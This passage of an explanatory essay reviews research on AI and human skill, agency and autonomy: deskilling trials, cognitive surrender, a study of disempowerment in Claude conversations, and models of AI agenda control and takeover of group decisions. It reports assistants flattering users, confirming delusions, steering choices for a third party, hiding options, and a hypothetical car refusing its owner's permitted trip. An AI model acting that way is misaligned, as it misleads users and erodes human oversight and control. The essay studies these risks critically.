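In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' shorter experiments, people who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who used a neutral one to feel that they had talked it through enough (a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation). Someone who feels that way has less reason to call a friend who might disagree. But in the three-week experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others. This result doesn't show whether they disagreed less during that time, which is what matters for Delacroix.

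### More accurate but narrower

Most of the worrying cases so far involve error or flattery. Cases in which the assistant is right are harder to judge. A town councillor, for example, might once have thought of a dozen points about any proposal and got four of them wrong. Now she asks an excellent assistant, thinks of the five points it mentions and gets all five right. Her beliefs are more accurate, but fewer points occur to her.

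If the other seven points were trivial or mistaken, she has lost nothing and saved an evening. She may even be better off, because a person who worries about everything can miss what matters. Thinking of fewer things is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful if she stops thinking of things that would have changed her decision. A test of her accuracy would not detect this, because it only examines the beliefs she has.

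Delacroix's claim fits her situation better than existential drift does, because it concerns what happens between people. Drift opens a gap between one person and the world that other people share. If the whole council uses the same assistant, no such gap opens, because the colleagues who might have corrected her have narrowed in the same way.

Some invented numbers show how a group can lose even when every member gains. Suppose that a proposal has a hidden flaw, and that each of nine councillors has an independent 20% chance of spotting it unaided. The chance that at least one of them does is

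1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

Now suppose they all rely on an assistant that has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw. Each councillor is two and a half times as likely to know about it, but the chance that at least one of them knows has fallen from 87% to 50%, because all nine miss the flaw if the assistant does.

The councillors would do best to write down their own concerns before consulting the assistant, which would raise the council's chance of catching the flaw to about 93%. That figure assumes they are still as good at finding flaws by themselves as they were before they began using it. If years of asking the assistant had cut each councillor's own chance from 20% to 5%, the same procedure would catch the flaw only 68% of the time.

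## Habit and skill: what people stop practising

The last of those calculations assumed that the nine councillors had become worse at spotting flaws because they had spent years asking an assistant. Whether that is realistic depends on how people acquire such abilities and how quickly they lose them without practice.

The American philosophers William James and John Dewey used "habit" more broadly than its everyday sense, to mean a readiness that people acquire by acting and that makes later action easy. James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that habit makes movements simpler, more accurate and less tiring, and frees attention for other things. A child learning to write has to think about each letter, while an adult thinks about what she wants to say. Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), stressed that a habit is a way of responding to a class of situations and includes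 being sensitive to them. An experienced editor notices when a paragraph contradicts the one before it, even if she isn't looking for contradictions.

Judgement depends on habit as much as handwriting does. A nurse who can see that a patient is about to get worse has watched hundreds of patients and found out afterwards whether she was right. Reading a list of warning signs or watching a machine get the answer would not give her the same skill. Asking an AI assistant is also a habit. It gets easier with repetition, until a person types the question before trying to answer it.

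### The offloading loop

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to an outside aid, as people do when they write a shopping list. Offloading can reinforce itself if it weakens the skill it replaces. Suppose the building surveyor from the earlier example finds paragraphs about damp hard to write, so she leaves them to the assistant. With less practice, she becomes slower and clumsier at writing them. The assistant's drafts then compare even better with her own, so she has more reason to use them. The loop can also run the other way, since someone who keeps practising gets better and needs less help.

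A toy model makes this more precise. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Let *s* be the surveyor's skill, from 0 to 1, and *p* the share of tasks she does unaided. Each month, unaided work closes part of the gap between her skill and the maximum, while the tasks she hands over let part of her skill decay:

change in s = gp(1 − s) − d(1 − p)s

The learning rate g is 0.10 and the decay rate d is 0.05. Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a resting level of

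s = gp / (gp + d(1 − p))

If she does 80% of her tasks unaided, her skill settles at about 0.89. At 50% it settles at 0.67, and at 20% at 0.33. She loses the least skill from the first tasks she gives up, since going from 80% to 50% lowers it by 0.22, and going from 50% to 20% lowers it by another 0.33.

This version has no feedback loop, because p stays the same whatever happens to s. Suppose instead that she does 80% of her tasks unaided when her skill is above 0.6, since asking for help is then hardly worth the trouble, but only 20% when it is below. Two surveyors with the same job and the same assistant can now end up with very different levels of skill. One who starts at 0.7 rises to 0.89, and one who starts at 0.5 sinks to 0.33. If a better assistant then makes asking worthwhile for anyone whose skill is below 0.9, the surveyor at 0.89 starts to delegate and sinks to 0.33 as well, although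 her skill had not declined beforehand.

With the original assistant, a surveyor whose skill is at 0.33 could recover if her firm made her do 80% of her tasks unaided. Her skill would pass 0.6 after about seven months, and she would then keep practising by choice. Without the firm's requirement, her skill would stay at 0.33. A loss can therefore last indefinitely even though it is reversible, which matters for the dispute about permanence.

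The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that all practice is equally good and that a person learns nothing from work she does with help. It also assumes that relearning a skill is as hard as learning it the first time, and that skill can fall to zero without practice, whereas most adults can still ride a bicycle after twenty years of not riding.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, built a more elaborate model with two human abilities, accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems. AI can strengthen or weaken the way each ability sustains itself and the other. In one range of settings, if reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, there is no longer a stable level at which both abilities could settle. Other settings produce improvement. Such models show that a runaway loss is a coherent idea, but data are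 needed to establish whether one is happening. Jolakoski and colleagues themselves call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis.

### People who already have the skill

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for skill loss among experts because it has a standard measure of a doctor's performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video during the examination and flag suspicious spots.

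Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of their unaided examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. If AI caused the whole drop, then in about six of every hundred unaided examinations, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

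But nobody randomly assigned the doctors or the patients, so the second group of patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

A longer Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, and their rate was 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment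 for differences between the patients, this last rate was no better than their rate before AI, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from using it.

The two results may both be right. The Norwegian figures are consistent with a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors, though probably a smaller one than the Polish study estimated. The Norwegians also spent the final phase working entirely without AI, so practice could have reversed a temporary decline, whereas the Polish doctors were working in centres where AI was now routine. And AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later unaided work, but it compared only six endoscopists.

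On this evidence, deskilling among experts is plausible but unproven.

### People who are still learning

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire a skill in the first place. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats this as a more awkward problem for employers than the loss of existing skills. The evidence on beginners is better, because researchers can randomly assign learners to different kinds of help.

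Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes, and another had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The third had a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*.

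The students then took an exam without any AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of this and similar trials, gives the results:

| Group | Practice problems, compared with textbooks only | Exam without AI, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat interface | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Hints and teachers' input | 127% better | No detectable deficit |

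A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked very well. Educational psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what they can still do later and in different conditions. Retrieving a fact from memory or finding one's own mistake makes practice feel harder, but it often makes the learning last longer. An assistant that spares students this effort may make practice less effective.

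In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among professional programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar programming library, and gave some of them an AI assistant. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

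The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), an account of the same experiment, reports that twelve engineers who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged less than 40%. Another twelve, who used it to understand the library, for instance by asking for explanations, averaged at least 65%, close to the group without AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, and the more capable ones may have been more inclined to ask for explanations. They also took the quiz minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence about their skill a year later.

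*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also give up more easily after using AI, in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

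Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. They dropped 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment they screened everyone with a test before AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

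Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't weaken arithmetic skills that people learned at school. More likely, the AI group had missed the warm-up, or had got used to instant answers and resented losing them. The experiment supports the first step of the loop, in which help replaces practice, but it isn't evidence that skills decay.

### Brain scans and longer studies

The best-known study in this field, by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025), is also one of the weakest. The researchers had 54 people write short essays in three sessions over four months, with ChatGPT, a search engine or no aid, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions. Those who now wrote without ChatGPT still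 showed some of these effects, according to *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool to help people reflect on their AI use. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that such a design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings and did not make clear how they had allowed for false positives. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the unaided group.

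The quoting test doesn't show that people failed to understand the argument, because they may find it hard to quote a sentence they didn't write. The search-engine group also quoted as well as the unaided group, which doesn't fit the idea that people build up more cognitive debt the more they delegate. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay that ChatGPT has largely written for them, but very poor evidence of lasting harm to the brain.

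Two studies in Fan's review cover longer periods. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions over ten years on a platform that adapts its exercises to each student. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could do for them. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. If the students had simply been weaker, both scores should have fallen, so the most natural explanation is that AI was answering the unsupervised questions. But the researchers did not assign students to use AI, and the years after ChatGPT's release differed from earlier ones in other ways.

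Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether they could catch up. That question is crucial to predictions such as Krook's in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) that human autonomy will decline irrevocably. Fan also warns against drawing conclusions about whole populations. The trials measure skill in at most about a thousand people, and the records of millions of conversations with assistants include no test of what users can do alone.

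### When help from AI builds skill

Some trials found benefits instead of harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), also in Fan's review, gave some of 211 participants an assistant and then tested everyone without it under supervision. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage as soon as they had to work without it.

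Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 participants practise responding to other people with empathy, while an AI evaluated each attempt and suggested improvements. This reversed the usual division of labour, because people did all the work themselves and the AI gave them patient criticism, which most of them rarely get. Participants improved by almost a full standard deviation on most of the measures, a very large effect for any kind of teaching.

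More effort is not always better, though. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of AI feedback given to 329 students over a semester. Students who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who received specific directions, and beginners often did not know what to do with the questions. Feedback that combined questions and directions worked best.

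These results make it hard to argue that AI itself destroys skill. They fit a narrower hypothesis, that people learn when they do the thinking themselves but not when the assistant does it for them. Fan thinks this is a strong candidate but not yet established, because researchers have randomised the kind of help people are offered but never how people use it. If it is right, the toy model would also need to change, because tasks done with the right kind of help would count as practice.

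People's default use of AI is less encouraging. In the second of the fraction experiments, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and only 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification. Anthropic classified nearly half of about 575,000 student conversations with its assistant as direct requests with minimal engagement. A tutor that gives hints helps only people who can't easily get the answers from another assistant.

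### Cognitive surrender

People can also fail to use a skill they still have. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with strategic offloading, such as using a calculator while working through a problem oneself. The difference matters for the loop because surrender removes the practice people get from trying a problem themselves and then comparing answers.

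In three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles designed so that the first answer to come to mind is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

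In the first experiment, people without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. With AI, they got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. When people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted that answer four times out of five. Having AI also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, even though it was wrong about half the time. Similarly, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when it was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate.

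The four-out-of-five figure probably overstates how many people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make on their own, so some participants may have worked through the puzzle, made the same mistake and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence, because it shows that wrong advice led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

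Shaw and Nave point out that surrender isn't always irrational, and their own figures illustrate this. If the chatbot is right a fraction *q* of the time, people with access to it do as well as people without it when

71q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

which gives q ≈ 0.36. On these puzzles, people would gain from having a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time. A current assistant is right far more often than that on most everyday questions, so someone who accepts all its answers may well make fewer mistakes than someone who insists on thinking for herself. The cost comes in the cases where it is wrong.

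People also scrutinise answers more when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20%. That is a substantial improvement for a small reward, but they still accepted most of the wrong advice.

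### Which losses matter

People can lose many skills without much harm. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator may forget how to multiply 17 by 23 in her head. This matters little, because the calculator is practically never wrong, she can tell when it has broken, and a new one is cheap. But she still needs a rough sense of the size of the answer, so that if a slip of the finger gives 3,910 instead of 391, she notices before she sends the bill.

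Language models make mistakes that are harder to see, since a wrong paragraph reads as smoothly as a right one. The skill of checking them is therefore more valuable than the shopkeeper's, and it may also be easier to lose. In the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging questions, which test whether a programmer can find what is wrong with a piece of code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic suggests that this is how they learned to debug, as James or Dewey would have predicted.

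Checking is becoming a larger part of many jobs. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers said that AI had moved them from "doing" to "overseeing". But people have mostly learned to oversee a task by doing it. A senior surveyor recognises an implausible sentence about damp because she has inspected hundreds of damp walls and written the reports herself.

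Human supervision can decline enough to outweigh improvements in the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes a serious mistake in 10% of reports and the surveyor catches 80% of them, so 2% of reports leave the office with a serious mistake. A few years later, the assistant makes a serious mistake in only 5% of reports, but the surveyor is out of practice and catches 40%, so 3% go out with one. When mistakes are rarer, she also gets less practice at catching them and less of the prompt feedback that made people more careful in the puzzle experiment.

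One reply is that machines can also do the checking. Programmers already run automatic tests on their code, and a second AI model can review the work of the first. This helps a great deal where there is a clear standard of correctness. But two models trained on similar text may miss the same mistake, and when they disagree, someone has to decide which one to believe. Supporters of the catastrophe-first view also have reason to care whether people keep the skill of checking, because their safeguards depend partly on engineers who can tell when an agent is doing something its operators did not intend.

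The damage could also take years to appear. Nearly everyone who now supervises AI systems learned the job before those systems existed. Fan calls what they learned the existing stock of skill, and notes that records of AI use mostly show experienced people drawing on it. A firm could stop training its juniors properly today and see no fall in quality until its seniors retire, and by then few people would be left to teach the skill.

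## Agency: who decides when an AI system advises or acts

Evidence about skill does not show whether people who rely on AI still run their own lives. A surveyor who can no longer write about damp without help may still choose where she lives, whom she marries and how she votes. A man who asks an assistant every Friday how to spend his weekend has lost no skill, but he no longer plans his own weekends.

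A person can lose agency, autonomy, power or control and keep the other three. But writers on AI often use the four words interchangeably to describe what they fear people will lose when AI systems advise or act.

### Four things a person can lose

Policy documents on AI disagree about what threatens human autonomy. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, argues that autonomy has two dimensions, which face different threats. *Authenticity* means that the beliefs, values and motives people act on are their own and not, for example, the result of manipulation. *Agency* means that people can make and carry out choices that matter, which takes freedom and worthwhile options. Prunkl uses "autonomy" for both together, but the word also has a narrower sense, acting on beliefs and values that one would endorse on reflection, which is close to what she calls authenticity.

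Suppose a wealthy man cuts his daughter out of his will because his brother-in-law has persuaded him, with invented stories, that she despises him. He had plenty of options and did what he chose, so his agency is intact. But he would reject the choice if he knew the truth, so he has lost autonomy in the narrower sense. A political prisoner may have autonomy but little agency, because she knows exactly what she thinks of the government and why, but can do almost nothing about it. Protecting people from liars would help the man but not the prisoner.

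The two dimensions can also affect each other. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he never wanted them. Similarly, someone who sees only what a recommendation system selects may come to want only that, in which case losing options has changed their values.

*Power* is influence over what happens. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* defines disempowerment as humans, or the values they endorse, losing causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future. A voter in a large country can choose a party freely and for her own reasons, yet have almost no power over the result. Power is also partly relative. A tenant gains agency but loses power if an AI system helps her write better legal letters and helps her landlord even more.

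*Control* is harder to define, and Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that people who discuss "loss of control" at length often don't say what control is. They base their definition on the "setting and getting of goals". A taxi passenger sets the destination and gets there, though the driver chooses the route. If an assistant orders a woman's groceries before she has thought about dinner, and she likes everything in the bag, she gets what she wanted without having set a goal.

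Calling machines autonomous also causes confusion. Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* separates human self-rule from "functional autonomy", the ability to operate without outside control, which bees and robot vacuum cleaners have. A machine can gain functional autonomy without reducing anyone's self-rule. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, leaves its owner's values unchanged and gives the owner more time to act on them.

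### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large study of whether real conversations with an AI assistant disempower users. They consider people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values.

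Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might nudge her, without her noticing, towards the view that economic needs outweigh the environment. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks about them, but be short of time and submit a comment the assistant drafted that misstates her position.

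This definition mostly concerns autonomy in the narrower sense. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her values within it counts as empowered. The definition also leaves out harmless deskilling, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, and ordinary deference, such as a child's to a parent.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, using a tool that kept the conversations private. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. These are ratings of *potential*, because it is rarely clear from a transcript what a user truly values. For example, a conversation has severe potential for distorted beliefs if the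 assistant confirms a delusion, and for distorted actions if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

The table gives the share of all conversations that had severe potential for harm, and the share with signs that the harm had occurred. The figure for severe action distortion comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

| Kind of disempowerment | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
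|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Actions out of line with values | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate cases are more common, and their rate varies by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of all use and had a rate below 1%.

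The assistant distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too emphatically with what they already thought than by making things up, which it seldom did. For instance, it agreed with users who thought that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. In other conversations it called someone's partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or wrote romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for these responses and rarely objected, though some later regretted sending the messages and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

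Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, which makes sense if they hadn't noticed the mistake. Users who had acted against their values gave much lower ratings than average. That result is partly built into the method, because the researchers treated expressed regret as one sign of such actions.

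These ratings matter because developers train assistants partly on what people say they prefer. The experiments on sycophancy pointed to the same problem. A model that predicts people's preferences also sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the researchers could not establish the cause. One possible explanation is that as models improve, fewer people complain about failed tasks, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

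### How far to trust the figures

The true rate of harm could well be higher than the rate in the table. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether someone came back every night for a year or regretted a decision without telling Claude.

The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. When the researchers looked for users who treated the assistant as a master, the classifier also flagged users who had ordered the assistant to call *them* master.

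A bigger problem is that the study has no baseline for comparison. A woman who describes a quarrel to her best friend may also hear that her boyfriend is toxic and she should leave. Nobody has rated 1.5 million conversations between friends, so we don't know whether 8% is high or low for talk about relationships. The study also can't show whether people who use Claude end up less autonomous than they would have been without it.

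Anthropic developed Claude, supplied the conversations and employed two of the four researchers, which is a reason for caution. But the other two had worked with Jan Kulveit on the thesis of gradual disempowerment, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Outsiders can't check the result against the same conversations, but they can use the published prompts to repeat the study on another company's assistant.

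Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* admits that the analyses developers publish often answer the developers' own questions. In spring 2026, the company let three outside institutions design studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic says its advice on setting up the studies was technical and that it did not steer them towards flattering results. This is better than no outside access, but the company still runs the tool and holds the data.

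The study is fairly good evidence that severe distortion was rare in conversations with one assistant during one week. It provides no evidence about people who keep their own values but have less and less say in what happens.

### Three ways for a group to lose a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) addresses that kind of loss. Moon, a mathematician, and Boudreaux, a policy researcher, both work at RAND, an American policy research institute. Their model uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' conflicting preferences into one decision. It relies on *decisive coalitions*, which are sets of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any member would leave the rest unable to settle the matter.

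Suppose five people on a council's housing panel decide by majority vote. Any three of them are just enough to decide the outcome, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, all human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could change this.

In *human disenfranchisement*, people lose their part in a decision. The council lets software handle routine cases and cuts the panel from five members to three. Two members can now decide, and the two who were removed have no say.

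In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems become members of the deciding group. If the council instead keeps its five human members and gives two AI systems a vote each, there are seven votes and a majority is four. Of the 35 possible groups of four voters, 30 include at least one AI system. If the two systems vote alike, they need only two people to join them for a majority, while people who disagree with both systems need four of the five.

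In *AI agenda control*, people cast all the votes, but an AI system determines which options they vote on. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism, because people never learn about the options the system excluded.

Agenda control can work even if every option reaches the panel. In a standard example from social choice theory, three people choose a site for a clinic. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C and then put the winner against A, A wins. The site that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

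Moon and Boudreaux want governments and companies to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. An auditor could detect the first two mechanisms from a list of voters. To detect agenda control, the auditor would also need to know what the AI system had left out or how it had ordered the votes.

They also describe a final stage, in which there is only one minimal coalition and it decides everything. That condition alone does not show that people have lost their agency. A jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, so it matters who is in the coalition. Boudreaux argues that if AI systems were in it, the change might be irreversible. The systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.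 These predictions about institutions are plausible, but they are not mathematical results.

One warning sign Boudreaux suggests watching is how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate could mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the recommendations have improved. He also suggests tracking how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of decision a system handles, which are easier to interpret.

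### Choosing from a shortlist

A calculation shows how much agenda control can worsen one person's choice. A woman is looking for a flat, and 100 are available within her budget. Her assistant shortlists three, and she takes the one she likes best. If the assistant ignored her preferences and listed flats whose advertisements it could read easily, where would her choice come in her own ranking of all 100?

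The three shortlisted flats divide the other 97 in her ranking into four groups: those above the best of the three, two groups in between, and those below the worst. If the shortlist is random, the groups are equally large on average, so about 24 flats rank above her choice. Its average rank is

(100 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 25.25

or about 25th. There is a 73% chance that none of her ten favourites was on the list. Yet nobody deceived or overruled her, and she took the flat she liked best of those she saw.

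A longer list helps a lot. From a list of ten flats picked at random, she would choose about her 9th favourite on average, and from twenty, about her 5th.

An assistant that knew her preferences but served a landlord could leave her worse off than random selection would. It could get her to take the flat she would rank 60th by showing her only that flat and those she would rank 75th and 90th. She would still choose freely, but the assistant could steer her this way to any of the 100 flats except her bottom two.

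But she can't visit 100 flats. If she had time to see five at random without the assistant, she would get about her 17th favourite on average. An assistant that picked three at random from her top twenty would get her about her 5th favourite, even though it hid the other 97 flats from her. Whether a shortlist helps or harms her depends on how well it reflects what she wants, which she can't judge from the three flats she sees.

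She can find out by looking at ten of the rejected flats. She should expect to prefer two or three of them to her choice if the shortlist was random, and usually none or one if it came from her top twenty. This takes an afternoon, and she will only do it if she suspects it is worthwhile. Boudreaux instead sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

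### Krook's tipping point

An assistant that always served its user would make such precautions unnecessary. Krook, of the University of Antwerp, argues that people would lose their autonomy even then. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of what people can do, and supposes that it acts in humanity's best interests. Catastrophe as its opponents usually picture it does not happen. His argument rests on four assumptions:

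1. People are autonomous, and no reward can make up for losing that.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it would be illogical to go on making worse ones themselves.
4. Institutions will then come to resist human decisions, because AI makes them faster and better.

Krook defends the first with the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that their slaves were content, and nobody today thinks that contentment would have justified slavery. But slavery was forced on people, covered their whole lives and left them at the mercy of an owner. The example supports only the claim that no comfort could make up for losing control in that way. People who join the army or a monastery also give up much of their control over their lives, and most of us don't think that their sacrifice goes uncompensated.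 Krook needs to show that relying on AI would be more like slavery than like joining a monastery. Whether a person can leave seems important to that comparison.

The second assumption has become easier to accept since he wrote in 2025. He relies partly on rising exam marks, which have a ceiling, but also on a finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. But these tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. Whether to have a third child may have no such answer, because it depends on what the parents care about and is partly up to them. AI may therefore be furthest from "knowing better" in the decisions that matter most to autonomy.

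The third assumption seems to conflict with the first. If no reward makes up for lost autonomy, handing it over is never the logical choice, however good the advice. The best way to reconcile them is to say each decision is too small to matter by itself. Letting an app pick tonight's film doesn't take away anyone's autonomy, and neither does the next such choice, but a person who reasons this way every time may eventually hand over all of it. Krook also expects people to delegate out of tiredness and laziness, whether or not it is logical.

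His own evidence suggests that people are choosy about what they delegate. In one survey he cites, people were willing to take legal advice from a language model on tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not on divorce. In the Claude conversations, however, users asked for verdicts and scripts most often when talking about relationships. Perhaps people say in surveys that they would keep such matters to themselves, but behave differently after a quarrel.

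Krook uses driverless cars to discuss the fourth assumption. He cites insurance data showing that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Figures like these will lead people to ask whether anyone should still be allowed to drive. He also imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because it is raining. Institutions can also pressure people to defer to AI without banning human decisions. Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* points out that judges may feel pressure to follow an AI system's assessment of how risky a defendant is. Judges can blame the software if they follow its advice, but have to answer for the decision themselves if they release a defendant against that advice and he reoffends.

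Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run the life of a person it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, while touring the world, and told a judge "I just want my life back". The comparison conveys well how it feels to have someone else run your life, but Spears objected for years and went to court, whereas most people who use AI assistants are glad of the help. She also got out because a court outside the arrangement could end it. If AI systems advised the court too, and judges hardly ever went against them, getting out that way would be much harder.

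Delegation can grow steadily for years and remain reversible while people and institutions can still take decisions back. If there is a tipping point, it would come when they lose that ability and delegation becomes hard to reverse. Krook doesn't say how much delegation that would take, and no one has measured it. He calls the decline "irrevocable" at the start of his paper, but near the end he makes a weaker and much better supported claim, that people may need a long time to learn to decide for themselves again.

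### When handing over a decision makes sense

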